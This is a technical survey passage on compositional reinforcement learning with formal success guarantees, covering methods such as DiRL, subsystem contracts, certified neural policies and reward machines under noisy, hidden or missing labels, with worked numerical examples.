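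C and D are hard to compute because the agent has to know or estimate the transition probabilities and then solve a new decision problem over all the states. This takes about as much work as solving the combined task directly, which would make the bound unnecessary. The simpler limit C ≤ max r<sub>C</sub>/(1 − γ) avoids solving the new problem, but with γ = 0.99 it gives about 50 in this example, for a value that cannot exceed 1.

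If moves are deterministic and the tasks differ only at their goals, r<sub>C</sub> is 0 for "or" and the lower bound is exact. The bound for "and" can still be loose, because ordinary value functions reflect only the best goal. In the four-room building, the upper bound for "top and left" is 1.2, but the true value is 0.5. Adamczyk and colleagues mainly use the bounds to speed up training, by correcting estimates that violate them. This helped in a small deterministic gridworld, but the agent still had to learn the combined task.

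### Linearly solvable MDPs

Value functions can still be combined exactly in one class of random environments, linearly solvable MDPs, provided all the tasks share the same final states. Adamczyk and colleagues credit Todorov with proving this in 2009. In a linearly solvable MDP, the agent chooses transition probabilities directly instead of choosing from a list of actions. The environment has default transition probabilities p, and the agent can replace them with others for a penalty that grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p. It cannot make a transition possible if it is impossible under p.

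If V is the optimal value, the quantity z = e<sup>V</sup> satisfies

z(s) = e<sup>r(s)</sup> · Σ<sub>s′</sub> p(s′ | s) · z(s′)

This equation has no maximum and is linear in z, so adding the solutions for two tasks solves the task whose final values of z are the sums of the two tasks' final values. A maximum would prevent this because, unlike a sum, it can't generally be swapped with an average.

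Suppose the default move, like action c, leads to goal 1 or goal 2 with probability 0.5 each. A desired goal has z = 1 and an undesired one has z = 0. For goal 1 alone, z at the start is 0.5, so V = ln 0.5, about −0.69, which is the penalty for steering every attempt to goal 1. Goal 2 has the same z and V. For "goal 1 or goal 2", adding the two z values gives z = 1, so V = 0. This is correct because the default move always reaches one of the two goals and incurs no penalty.

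The "or" in this method is soft. If a goal is desired in both tasks, its z becomes 2, so the goal has a higher value in the combined task than in either original task. The exact result also depends on the agent being free to change the odds, so it does not apply to an agent that can only take or leave a fixed action like c.

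## Success probabilities for composed policies

Random outcomes make it hard to combine learned policies optimally. It is easier to guarantee that the composed policy completes the task with at least a stated probability, even if a better policy exists. For example, if an agent gets coffee with probability 0.9 and, once it has the coffee, delivers it with probability 0.9, the errand succeeds with probability 0.81. This result is correct only if someone has measured or proved those two probabilities.

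### From a formula to a graph of subtasks

Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, built a learning algorithm, DiRL, around this product. It takes tasks written in SpectRL, a small specification language with four constructions:

- **achieve b:** reach a state where b is true.
- **φ ensuring b:** satisfy φ, with b true in every state along the way.
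- **φ₁; φ₂:** satisfy φ₁ and then φ₂.
- **φ₁ or φ₂:** satisfy at least one of the two.

In SpectRL, the coffee task is written "(achieve coffee; achieve office) ensuring no decoration". Every SpectRL formula is co-safe, so the language cannot express an endless patrol. It also has no operator for "the next step", so expressing a deadline requires a clock in the environment's state.

DiRL translates the formula into an abstract graph. Each vertex stands for a region of states, such as the squares with coffee, and each edge for the subtask of getting from one region to the next without breaking the safety rule. An "or" makes the graph branch, so if two coffee machines have separate predicates, one path leads through each machine. The graph has no loops, and it has at most one more vertex than the formula has operators. By Theorem 3.4 of the paper, a trajectory satisfies the formula exactly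 when it follows some path through the graph from the start to a final vertex.

The graph depends only on the formula, so it can contain an edge that the agent cannot follow because a wall blocks the way. This becomes apparent when the agent fails to learn a policy for that edge.

### A lower bound from the edges

Let P(e) be the probability that the policy for edge e safely reaches the next region. DiRL gives the edge a cost of −log P(e). Adding costs along a path is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the cheapest path has the highest product. DiRL looks for it with a version of Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest paths:

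1. From the start, train a policy for each outgoing edge and estimate its success probability by simulation.
2. Among the vertices not yet processed, pick the one with the cheapest known path.
3. Run the policies along that path and collect the states in which the agent arrives.
4. Train a policy for each outgoing edge, starting from those states, and estimate its cost.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the cheapest vertex is a final one, then return the policies along its path.

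By Theorem 4.2, if the path ρ has total cost c(ρ), the returned policy satisfies the task with probability at least e<sup>−c(ρ)</sup>. For three edges with success probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98, the costs are about 0.051, 0.105 and 0.020. They add up to about 0.177, and e<sup>−0.177</sup> is about 0.838, the product of the three probabilities.

The proof has three steps:

1. Following the chosen path safely is one way to satisfy the task, so the satisfaction probability is at least the probability of following the path.
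2. Divide the trajectory at the first moment when the agent safely reaches each region on the path. The probability of following the path is at least the probability that every piece of this division succeeds.
3. The probability that every piece succeeds is the probability that the first one does, times the probability that the others do given that the first did. Because the environment is an MDP, the later pieces depend only on the state in which the agent arrives. DiRL measures the second edge from exactly this distribution of arrival states, so the second factor starts with P(e₂). Repeating the argument gives the full product.

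The first two steps are inequalities because an agent can succeed by accident. If it misses the first coffee machine, happens to reach the second and then finds the office, it has completed the task, but the product does not include this success.

The proof assumes the Markov property. It also assumes that the agent can check in any state whether the predicate is true, which is the static labelling assumption again. It doesn't require deterministic transitions or exact values. The policies don't have to be well trained either, because a poor policy just gets a low P(e).

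### Which starting states count

Step 3 of the proof fails if the designer estimates an edge's success probability from the wrong starting states. Suppose the coffee region has ten squares, and the policy for reaching the office always succeeds from nine of them and never from the tenth. A test from random squares gives a success rate of 90 per cent. But if the coffee policy always stops on the tenth square, the true success probability of the whole chain is 0.

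DiRL would measure a success probability of 0 for this edge, because it tests from the states where the earlier policies leave the agent. It also trains the edge policy from those states, so the agent may learn a way out of the tenth square. However, the measurement is valid only for that particular chain of policies. Retraining the coffee policy may change the squares where the agent arrives, which would invalidate the measurements for all later edges.

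### Allowing for sampling error

In practice, the designer has only estimates of the three probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality says that after n independent runs, an estimate exceeds the true probability by t or more with probability at most e<sup>−2nt²</sup>. To be 95 per cent confident about all three edges at once, allow each a failure probability of 0.05/3. A margin of 0.02 then requires

n = ln(60) / (2 × 0.02²) ≈ 5,118

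With about 5,100 runs per edge, the designer can subtract 0.02 from each estimated success probability and promise an overall probability of 0.93 × 0.88 × 0.96, or about 0.786, instead of the 0.838 obtained from the unadjusted estimates.

Testing the finished chain from start to end gives a tighter lower bound on its success probability with fewer runs. A single estimate with the same margin and confidence needs about 3,750 runs and supports a bound of about 0.818. The difference grows with the length of the chain. For 20 edges with estimates of 0.99 each, subtracting 0.02 from each estimate lowers their product from 0.818 to 0.544, while a test of the whole chain would still support a bound of about 0.798. Separate estimates are useful for choosing a path and reusing policies, but they are an inefficient way to certify one fixed chain.

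The runs must be new because DiRL tends to choose edges with high estimates, which makes the estimates along its chosen path more likely to be too high than too low. A run that reaches its time limit should count as a failure, which can only make the guarantee more conservative.

This is consistent with the impossibility of PAC guarantees for most such tasks, because the runs test one fixed policy and do not measure how far it is from the best policy.

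### Why the path may not be the best one

Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest path when every edge has a fixed weight, but in DiRL an edge's weight depends on the route the agent took to reach it. Suppose two routes lead to a hall. The north route succeeds with probability 0.95 but ends beside an obstacle, from where the best possible policy for the next edge succeeds with probability 0.5. The south route succeeds with probability 0.90 and ends at a clear spot, from where the next edge succeeds with probability 0.99. DiRL keeps the north route because it is more likely to reach the hall, so the overall success probability is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, whereas the south route would have given 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891.

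For this reason, Jothimurugan and colleagues call their search "an effective heuristic" in this setting. They also note that DiRL commits to one path through the graph, whereas the best policy may need to choose its next region depending on where it entered the current one. The lift that opens randomly in one of two corridors is an example. Theorem 4.2 still holds in these examples because it bounds the success probability of whatever path the search returns.

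### The 16-room experiment

Jothimurugan and colleagues tested DiRL in a 16-room building where the agent moves continuously by choosing a speed and a direction. The tasks are built from a basic unit in which the agent must reach the diagonally opposite corner of a rectangle of rooms by way of either of the other two corners, while avoiding obstacles. The five tasks ranged from half a unit to four units in a row.

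With all doors open, DiRL learned good policies for all five tasks, and the number of samples it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges in the graph. None of the other methods got beyond the second task, which has one full unit. These methods included the two reward-machine algorithms, QRM and HRM, which were given hand-written machines and denser rewards than usual. DiRL also learned all five tasks when some doors were blocked.

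The theorem allows random moves, but in this environment the new position was always the old one plus the chosen step. The policies were also deterministic, so the only randomness at test time was the agent's starting position near the centre of the first room. A success rate of 90 per cent here would mean that the policy works from 90 per cent of starting positions, not that it copes with random slips 90 per cent of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that splitting a long task makes it learnable, but weak evidence about how well the policies would handle random moves.

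DiRL could also restart the simulator in any state it had already seen. Without this ability, the agent has to replay the earlier policies each time it practises a later edge.

### Contracts between subsystems

Instead of measuring each edge's success probability from its actual starting states, one can require a minimum probability from every possible starting state. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach, treating each subtask policy as a subsystem with a set of entry states, a set of exit states and a time limit. Each subsystem's contract requires its policy to reach an exit state within the time limit with probability at least p from every entry state. Subsystems can be composed if, whenever any exit state of one is an entry state of another, all of its exit states are.

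A planner then works with a small high-level model, an MDP whose actions are the subsystems. Running subsystem c leads to its exit with probability p<sub>c</sub> and to a failure state otherwise. Theorem 1 states that if every subsystem fulfils its contract, any plan is at least as likely to succeed in the real environment as in the high-level model. To prove it, Neary and colleagues take each successful sequence of subsystems in the model and show that the matching trajectories in the environment are together at least as likely. No trajectory matches more than one sequence, so the probabilities can be added.

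In the example with ten coffee squares, the office policy has a contract of 0 because it fails from one entry state, even if the agent never reaches that state. Contracts are pessimistic in this way, but they don't depend on the preceding policy, so engineers can train subsystems in any order and reuse them in other tasks with the same contracts.

The theorem applies even if the transition probabilities are unknown and the agent sees only part of the state. The designer has to supply the entry and exit sets, and there must be a way to detect when a subsystem has reached its exit.

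Because the p<sub>c</sub> are variables, the planner can also start from a required success probability for the whole task and solve an optimisation problem for the smallest contracts that would achieve it. If a subsystem uses up its training budget without fulfilling its contract, the planner caps that subsystem's p<sub>c</sub> at the measured success rate and looks for another plan.

Neary and colleagues tried this in a labyrinth with 1,600 states, where one action in ten went wrong and the agent had to reach the goal with probability 0.95. The first plan took the shortest route, past lava. The subsystem for the first lava room needed a success probability of 0.97 but was stuck at 0.88 after 500,000 training steps. The planner switched to a longer route with five subsystems, each with a contract of 0.99, and the system met its target. This took less than two million steps, compared with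 about 30 million for a single policy trained on the whole task, though that policy wasn't given entry and exit sets. In a later test with four labyrinths built from the same six rooms, the agent solved the last one by reusing four subsystems without further training.

The theorem requires the minimum success probability over entry states, but Neary and colleagues estimated each contract from 300 runs that started in random entry states, which gives an average. 300 runs is also a small sample. If each of five subsystems succeeded in 297 of them, multiplying the observed rates would give about 0.95 for the chain, but an exact binomial calculation at 95 per cent joint confidence would support only about 0.967 for each subsystem and 0.845 for the chain. The success rates they measured for the complete system were close to the model's predictions, so the estimates worked well here, but they did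 not prove that every contract held.

### Certificates for neural policies

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) replaces the estimates with proofs. Its algorithm, CLAPS, takes the same SpectRL tasks and abstract graphs as DiRL. For each edge, it learns one neural network for the policy and another for a certificate called a reach-avoid supermartingale.

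The certificate is a function V that works like a danger score. It is never negative, and it has to satisfy these conditions:

- V is at most 1 in every starting state of the edge.
- V is at least λ in every unsafe state, for some number λ above 1.
- Outside the target, V stays above some positive number.
- Wherever the agent is outside the target and V is at most λ, the expected value of V after the next step is at most γV, for some γ below 1.

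If a quantity starts at 1 or less, is never negative and never rises on average, it reaches λ with probability at most 1/λ. Its expected value also keeps falling while the agent is outside the target, so the quantity cannot stay below λ forever unless the agent reaches the target. The agent therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ.

This bound comes from earlier work, and Theorem 2 of Žikelić and colleagues improves it. Suppose that no single step can change V by more than 0.5, and that λ = 100 and γ = 0.99. The score needs at least N = 198 steps to climb from 1 to 100. Dividing V by γ<sup>t</sup> at step t gives a quantity that still doesn't rise on average. To reach an unsafe state at step 198 or later, this quantity would have to reach at least 100/0.99<sup>198</sup>, or about 730. The probability of that is at most 1/730, so the guarantee improves from 0.99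 to about 0.9986. The general form is

P(success) ≥ 1 − γ<sup>N</sup>/λ

The printed proof freezes the rescaled quantity one step before the score reaches λ, which makes one of its equalities false. Freezing it when the score reaches λ fixes the proof and gives the same bound.

To check a certificate, a verifier tests a slightly stricter version of the conditions on a fine grid. The networks and the dynamics can change only by a limited amount between neighbouring grid points, so if the stricter conditions hold at those points, the original conditions hold at every state in between. When a point fails, the learner trains on it and tries again. Theorem 3 then multiplies the certified probabilities along a path. It doesn't matter which states in the next policy's starting region the previous policy reaches, because the certificate covers all of them.

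The proof requires the designer to supply the function that computes the next state, the exact distribution of the noise, the largest possible step and a limit on how strongly the dynamics can magnify small differences. The result is certain for that model, with no sampling error, but the proof no longer applies if the real noise is stronger than the modelled noise.

Žikelić and colleagues tested their method in a nine-room building with random disturbances at every step. The method could not certify one policy for the whole journey. For nine shorter journeys, with a limit of four hours each, it certified success probabilities from 57.7 to 75.1 per cent. The best certified path combined three of these journeys, with probabilities of 72.3, 61.5 and 74.5 per cent, and the reported probability for the whole task was 33.0 per cent. The plotted trajectories for these policies never touched a wall,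 so the true success rate was probably much higher. Certifying 90 per cent for a path of three journeys would require about 96.5 per cent for each.

### Learned models of each room

*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) assumes less about the dynamics than CLAPS does. The agent has a map of which rooms are connected, but it can learn about the inside of a room only by simulation. The running example is a warehouse robot that has to avoid forklifts and workers. Drawing the warehouse's floor plan is easy, but modelling everything that moves would be infeasible.

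For each room and each exit, the agent learns a policy together with a latent model, a small MDP that summarises the room. A loss function measures how far the latent model is from the real room. The theorems build on one another:

- Theorem 1 bounds the difference between a policy's value in the latent model and its value in the room in terms of the loss.
- Theorem 2 shows how to calculate a PAC bound on that difference from simulation.
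- Theorems 3 and 4 show that a planner with limited memory is enough, and that finding the best one means solving an MDP whose size depends on the map and not on the rooms.
- Theorem 5 extends the bounds from single rooms to the complete controller, so a small loss in every room means that the planner's predictions are close to the truth.

The planner needs memory because the best exit can depend on which door the agent entered through. The planner also accounts for the agent leaving through the wrong door.

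These values are discounted, so they never exceed the satisfaction probability. A lower bound on the value is therefore also a lower bound on the probability, but it is loose when the task takes many steps. Discounting also keeps the problem solvable with PAC methods.

Part of the guarantee comes from assuming that when the agent enters a room, its starting state, including the positions of the obstacles, follows a fixed distribution that depends only on the door, not on how the agent behaved in the previous room. This assumption removes the problem of the ten coffee squares by definition. In a real warehouse, a forklift that follows the robot through the door would violate it.

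Delgrange and colleagues tested the method against moving adversaries in a gridworld and in a version of the video game Doom where the agent sees only images. The controllers succeeded with high probability, and the latent models predicted values close to those observed. DQN, a standard deep version of Q-learning, struggled to find a policy.

The four methods differ most in which starting states a subtask's number covers and in what someone has to know beforehand:

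| Method | Starting states covered | Required knowledge | Kind of assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiRL | Those the previous policies deliver, on average | Simulator that can restart in states already seen | Exact for true probabilities, statistical in practice |
| Contracts | Every entry state | Entry and exit sets, simulator | Exact if the contracts hold, estimated in practice |
| CLAPS | Every state in the region | Dynamics, noise distribution, largest step | Proof about the model |
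| Latent models | A fixed distribution for each door | Map, simulator for each room | PAC bound on discounted values |

### Refining a task that the agent cannot learn

All four methods return a low success probability, or no policy, when one of the subtasks is too hard. Sometimes the specification makes the subtask too hard, for example when a target region includes a trap like the coffee room with the one-way door.

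Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present AutoSpec, which runs on top of an algorithm such as DiRL and edits the abstract graph. When an edge falls short of a required success probability, AutoSpec samples trajectories and tries four changes in turn:

1. **SeqRefine** shrinks the target region to the part that successful trajectories reached, and removes the areas where trajectories failed from the safe region.
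2. **AddRefine** inserts a waypoint built from the midpoints of successful trajectories.
3. **PastRefine** restricts the edge's starting region to the side from which the agent tends to succeed.
4. **OrRefine** adds a detour through another region that already has an edge to the target.

AutoSpec keeps the first change that lifts the edge above the threshold, and then the learning algorithm trains on the new graph.

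In separate nine-room tests, removing a trap from the goal region raised the satisfaction rate from 15 to 85 per cent, and adding a waypoint raised it from 20 to 90 per cent. In randomly generated buildings with 100 rooms, DiRL alone reached about 20 per cent. Adding AutoSpec raised this to about 60 per cent according to the paper's main text, or about 50 per cent according to its appendix. Training time rose from about 240 to 390 seconds. Ambadkar and colleagues calculated these rates by multiplying the success rates of the edges, which gives a valid lower bound only if they tested each edge from the states where the preceding policies end.

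AutoSpec's refinements need successful trajectories. When Ambadkar and colleagues combined AutoSpec with LSTS, an algorithm that spreads training over all the edges at once, some edges had no successes, so AutoSpec could not refine them.

By the soundness theorem, every trajectory that satisfies the refined task also satisfies the original one. This holds for the first three changes because they only shrink regions or add stops. The fourth replaces an edge with a detour that must obey the edge's safety rule throughout, so an agent that takes the detour still gets safely from the edge's original start to its target.

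This applies to single trajectories and does not imply that the agent becomes more likely to succeed. Every trajectory that satisfies the refined task also satisfies the original, so the highest possible satisfaction probability cannot rise and may fall. Refinement can help only by leading the agent to a good policy that it was failing to learn.

PastRefine can raise one edge's success rate while lowering another's. Suppose the agent always reaches a room halfway to the goal, arriving at one of ten squares at random, and can reach the goal from only four of them. The first edge succeeds 100 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent. PastRefine restricts the halfway region to the four good squares. The second edge then always succeeds, but the old policy for the first edge reaches the smaller region only 40 per cent of the time, so the product is still 40 per cent. The overall rate improves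 only if the agent can learn to aim for the four squares, which depends on the building and the learning algorithm.

The theorem also does not guarantee that AutoSpec will find a useful refinement when one exists. Ambadkar and colleagues argue that no sound method can guarantee this in general, because even deciding whether a given policy reaches a region with a required probability is undecidable in sufficiently complex continuous environments.

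## When labels are wrong, hidden or changing

A success probability is only as good as the labels behind it. When DiRL measures how often a policy reaches the coffee, it counts the runs in which the coffee proposition became true, so a faulty detector makes the measured probability wrong, along with the guarantee for the whole chain. The assumption of static labelling has four parts, which can fail separately:

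- Labels are correct. The detector reports coffee on coffee squares and nowhere else.
- Labels depend only on what the agent observes. If the agent observes only its square, the label cannot depend on whether the coffee machine is empty.
- Labels are available at every step.
- The labelling function does not change over time.

### Wrong labels

Suppose the coffee detector never misses coffee but has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm on each step without coffee, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one false alarm in 20 such steps is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A single false alarm puts the reward machine in u₁, "carrying coffee", even though the agent has none, and the machine has no transition back to u₀ to correct the error.

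What the agent learns depends on which labels determine the reward. If a program computes both the machine state and the reward from the detector's labels, plain Q-learning and CRM still converge, because the false alarms don't depend on anything hidden. However, the policy they converge to is optimal for the wrong task.

For example, let γ be 0.9 and let the agent start next to the office, ten steps from the nearest coffee. It could set out for the coffee and turn back early if a false alarm occurs on the way. This plan is worth about 0.24. Alternatively, it could walk into a wall next to the office until a false alarm occurs and then step inside. The value W of waiting satisfies

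W = 0.9 · (0.05 · 1 + 0.95 · W)

which gives about 0.31. Q-learning converges to the second plan, so the agent never fetches any coffee. More training does not help, because the estimates are correct for the reward the agent receives.

The other possibility is that the reward follows the true labels, for instance because a person checks whether the coffee has arrived. The agent then doesn't know the true machine state. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) models this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The full state is still the pair of environment state and machine state, but the agent observes only the environment state. The best action can now depend on the whole history, and the convergence theorem no longer applies.

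### Estimating the machine state

The simplest remedy is thresholding, which treats a proposition as true if its probability is at least, say, one half. This can fail when the proposition is rare. In an office with 2 coffee squares out of 108, a detection by the detector above means coffee with a probability of only

(2/108) / (2/108 + 0.05 · 106/108) ≈ 0.27

A threshold of 0.5 rejects every detection, even correct ones, so the agent never registers that it has coffee. Parac and colleagues found the same problem in a test where a detection was correct with probability 0.8. A threshold of 0.7 worked well, but 0.9 rejected every proposition and made learning impossible.

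Parac and colleagues instead keep a belief, a probability for each machine state. At each step, their update multiplies the belief in "no coffee yet" by the probability that there is no coffee at that step. In their example, the detector is right 99 per cent of the time, whether or not there is coffee. When it reports coffee at (3, 6), the belief in u₁ becomes 0.65. If the agent then walks into the wall twice and gets the same report each time, the belief rises to 0.88 and then to 0.96.

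The update treats every step as a new chance of finding coffee, but a square either has coffee or does not. If the detector's errors are independent across readings, three detections on the same square should raise the belief above 99.99 per cent. If the detector always gives the same reading on the same square, the repeats add no information and the belief should stay at 0.65. The value of 0.96 is wrong in both cases. The error is larger if the second reading is negative. With independent errors, the two readings cancel and the probability of coffee should fall to about 2 per cent, but the update leaves it at 0.65 because the machine cannot go back to u₀.

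This matters for learning because Parac and colleagues reward the agent for increases in its belief that it has completed the task. If the office detector is perfect, an agent that goes straight to the office after one coffee detection earns 0.65, but it earns 0.96 if it takes two pointless steps into the wall before leaving. They acknowledge that the belief can grow this way but saw little effect in their experiments.

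Li and colleagues did see an effect in their mining gridworld, where a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. Each move carries a penalty of 0.05, and reaching the depot without gold ends the episode with no reward for delivery. The robot has only an estimated probability that each square contains gold. When these probabilities were exact, all the methods were close to optimal. Thresholding worked despite small errors but failed once an error was large enough to misclassify a square. With the independent belief update, the robot usually dug in the same square repeatedly, although a square that yields no gold the first time never will. An update that took this into account was much more robust, but Li and colleagues note that it is hard to use outside small tabular problems.

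When the environment is partly hidden, even the best possible probabilities for each proposition can lead to a wrong belief about how much of the task is done. In the Kitchen task, each of three chores is already done with probability 1/3, but the robot can't see which are done until it enters the kitchen. The independent update treats each step outside as a new 1/3 chance that a given chore is done. After ten steps, it gives a probability of 98 per cent for each chore and 95 per cent for all three, but the true probability for all three is 1/27, or about 4 per cent. A robot that relies on this belief can return to its charger without doing any chores.

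Thresholding mislabels some crossings in the Traffic Light task. A car has to cross an intersection, collect a package and cross again on the way home, and it sees only what is ahead. If it reverses through the intersection, it can't see the light, which is red about 36 per cent of the time. Because this is below one half, thresholding labels every blind crossing as legal.

### Learning the belief from true machine states

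Li and colleagues propose learning the belief directly. Their method, Reward Machine State Modelling, trains a recurrent neural network, which can remember earlier inputs, to predict the true machine state from the history. The policy takes this prediction as an input. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true machine state. The average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the true probabilities of the machine states given each history.

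Their Theorem A.1 states that the resulting policy is optimal if every possible trajectory has a positive probability under the policy, the prediction network reaches the lowest possible loss, and the policy reaches the highest possible return. Taken literally, the first and third conditions conflict whenever some action is strictly worse than another, because an optimal policy never takes the worse one. Training the prediction network on data from a separate exploring policy would remove the conflict.

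If the agent observes the whole environment state, the history determines the true machine state. A perfect network outputs that state with certainty, and the problem reduces to the ordinary product MDP. The theorem adds less in a partly hidden environment, because it assumes the policy receives the whole history as well as the belief, and the history alone is enough to act optimally. The theorem also doesn't cover the experiments, where the policy received only the current observation and the belief.

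The experimental evidence is still good. Li and colleagues tested image-based versions of Traffic Light and Kitchen, with eight runs of each method. Policies using the learned belief performed about as well as those given the true machine state. Thresholding failed completely in Traffic Light, as did independent updating in Kitchen. A recurrent policy that did not use the reward machine performed poorly in both, although it has similar theoretical guarantees. The method's main drawback is that someone must supply the true machine states during training.

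Parac and colleagues assume less about how reliable the labels are. The agent must know for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded, but all other labels can be noisy. Their method also learns the reward machine, which the next section discusses. They tested detections that were correct 100, 90 and 80 per cent of the time, and in most tasks only the first proposition was noisy. At all three levels, the agent delivered coffee, or coffee and mail, about as well as an agent given a correct handwritten machine. It also managed to visit A, B, C and D in order at 90 per cent, but did less well at 80 because of one difficult run. A method that ignored the noise did well on these tasks when the labels were correct but much worse when they were noisy. These results are experimental, and no theorem guarantees convergence with noisy labels.

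A machine that is correct for true labels is not always the best one to run on noisy labels. When the coffee, office and decoration detectors were all noisy, the learned machine did better than the handwritten one. The handwritten machine goes straight from u₀ to success if coffee and the office appear in the same label, so false alarms add a little to the belief in success at every step. The program ends an episode once the belief in success or failure reaches one half. If false alarms completed the task with probability 1 per cent per step, the episode would end after 69 steps even if the agent had done nothing. This false belief grew more slowly with the learned machine.

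Parac and colleagues also replaced the simulated detectors with linear classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. The classifiers' average F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed detections on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. The agent performed below the optimum with either machine. A fixed classifier repeats the same error whenever it receives the same observation, which violates the belief update's independence assumption. This may explain part of the loss, but the experiment does not separate it from the effect of the classifiers' low accuracy.

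### Why counterfactual updates become biased

A designer can always make the label observable by adding it to the observation. This does not solve the problem of the coffee machine that is sometimes empty, because the probability of the next label still depends on something the agent can't see. It also creates a problem specific to CRM and QRM, which copy each experience to every machine state. This copying is valid only if the next observation doesn't depend on the machine state.

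*Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) shows how this fails in a building with three rooms and a hallway. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the green or the blue room, and eating it earns a reward of 1. The agent sees only the room it is in. A reward machine with four states can serve as its memory: no cookie, a cookie in an unknown one of the two rooms, a cookie in the green room, and a cookie in the blue room.

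Suppose that 40 per cent of the agent's visits to the green room happen in the first machine state, 40 per cent in the second and 20 per cent in the third. If the cookie is equally likely to appear in either room, the agent finds one on 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 40 per cent of these visits. Counterfactual updates then train the table for every machine state on this same mixture:

| Machine state | True chance of a cookie in the green room | Share in the copied data | Share after filtering |
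|---|---|---|---|
| No cookie | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Cookie in one of the rooms | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cookie in the green room | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Cookie in the blue room | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The last column shows a partial remedy by Toro Icarte and colleagues. The algorithm copies an experience to a machine state only if the agent's data show that its label can occur there. This removes the impossible experiences and corrects every row except the second, where both outcomes are possible but the copied data contain them in the wrong proportions.

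Ordinary Q-learning avoids this bias by using each experience only for the machine state in which it occurred. It still needs a machine whose state keeps enough information about the history. Toro Icarte and colleagues call a machine perfect if the current observation, machine state and action predict the next observation and reward as well as the whole history does. Their Theorem 5 shows that, with a perfect machine, a policy that is optimal over pairs of observation and machine state is also optimal for the original problem. The convergence argument for ordinary Q-learning applies because these pairs behave like an MDP, but counterfactual updates can still be biased, as the second row shows. In experiments with neural networks, the version with counterfactual updates learned faster but was less stable.

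### Missing labels

Labels can also be missing at some steps. Suppose a label arrives on 80 per cent of steps, the agent knows when one is missing, and the program computes the reward from the labels that arrive. A missing coffee label causes little delay, because the agent can stay on the coffee square until a label arrives, which takes 1.25 readings on average. A missing decoration label hides a violation permanently. With γ = 0.9, crossing a decoration, with a 20 per cent chance that its label is missing, gives a higher expected return than a safe detour that is 16 or more steps longer, since 0.9¹⁶ is less than 0.2.

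*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) studies a more extreme case, in which labels exist only for a fixed set of recorded trajectories. A classifier learns the labelling function from these recordings. For each new task, the reward machine computes rewards from the classifier's labels, and the agent trains on those rewards without seeing any true label or reward.

The classifier is a fixed function of the observed state, so Q-learning with a table would converge to the best policy for the classifier's labels. That policy may perform badly under the true labels, even if the classifier is very accurate. For example, a classifier that is right on 107 of the 108 squares is over 99 per cent accurate, but if it mistakes an empty square next to the office for coffee, an agent that starts near the office will "collect" coffee there and never deliver any. Training makes such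 errors matter more, because the agent learns to seek out states where the classifier's labels indicate progress.

Li and colleagues measured performance under the true labels, averaging over five training runs. In a gridworld that the agent saw as images, the recordings came from a random policy. The agent reached the maximum return of 1 both when visiting coloured triangles in order and when visiting colours in order while avoiding triangles. It averaged 0.94 on a third task, which involved six objects. In a simulation with a robot arm, two drawers and three boxes, no recording involved more than one box. The arm still learned to pick up all three in order, but it averaged 0.61 out of 1 on finding and lifting a green box that might be in a closed drawer.

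One comparison method learned to predict the rewards of whole tasks directly from the same recordings. In the robot simulation, the resulting policy earned a high return under the predicted rewards but almost none under the true labels.

Ground-Compose-Reinforce also estimates how close the agent is to making each proposition true or false, and uses these estimates for potential-based reward shaping. Errors in these estimates can slow learning but don't change which policy is optimal, whereas errors in the classifier change the task itself. Without the shaping, the robot arm received no reward on any of its three tasks.

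### Conditions on the state instead of labels

The symbolic reward machines of Krug and Neider replace labels with formulas about the observed state, called guards. Guards that lead from one machine state to different next states must never be true together, and some guard must be true in every environment state. Because a guard can mention only observed variables, its truth depends only on what the agent observes and can be checked at every step, so these two parts of static labelling hold by construction.

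With a known symbolic machine, Q-learning has the same convergence guarantee as with an ordinary reward machine. In a 15-by-11 office gridworld, it reached the optimum and matched QRM exactly when both used the same random seeds, because guards serve the same function as correct labels. Krug and Neider state that their neural versions have no such guarantee. In a continuous office and a modified Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb hills, these versions performed well but not optimally.

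Labels can still be wrong in effect, since a position reading that is one square off makes the wrong guard true. Guards also work best when the state consists of meaningful numbers, such as the coordinates and speeds in these experiments. It would be very hard to write "there is coffee here" as a linear formula over camera pixels.

A program can also learn the numbers in the guards from observed rewards. Krug and Neider prove that, with suitable formula templates, the learned machine eventually gives the same rewards as the true one if the agent sees every sequence of states infinitely often. In the continuous office, training ended with a guard whose boundaries were up to about 0.002 away from the true ones. The agent earned good returns, but the learned machine gave wrong rewards in the thin strips between the learned and true boundaries, so it was not equivalent to the true machine.

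The four remedies replace perfect labels with different requirements:

| Method | What it needs instead | What is proved about learning |
|---|---|---|
| Learned belief | True machine states during training | Optimal if the networks reach their best possible values |
| Belief update of Parac and colleagues | Known error rates, independent errors, certain episode outcomes | No convergence guarantee |
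| Ground-Compose-Reinforce | Recordings with correct labels | No guarantee for the true task |
| Symbolic reward machine | An accurate state in meaningful variables | Convergence with tables |

### A changing world and a changing labelling function

All four methods keep the true labelling function fixed, but objects in the environment can still move. A coffee machine can move overnight, for example, if the agent observes its position and the moves follow fixed probabilities. A symbolic guard can handle these moves by checking whether the agent's coordinates equal the machine's. A guard that checks for fixed coordinates, such as "x = 3 and y = 6", becomes incorrect once the machine moves.

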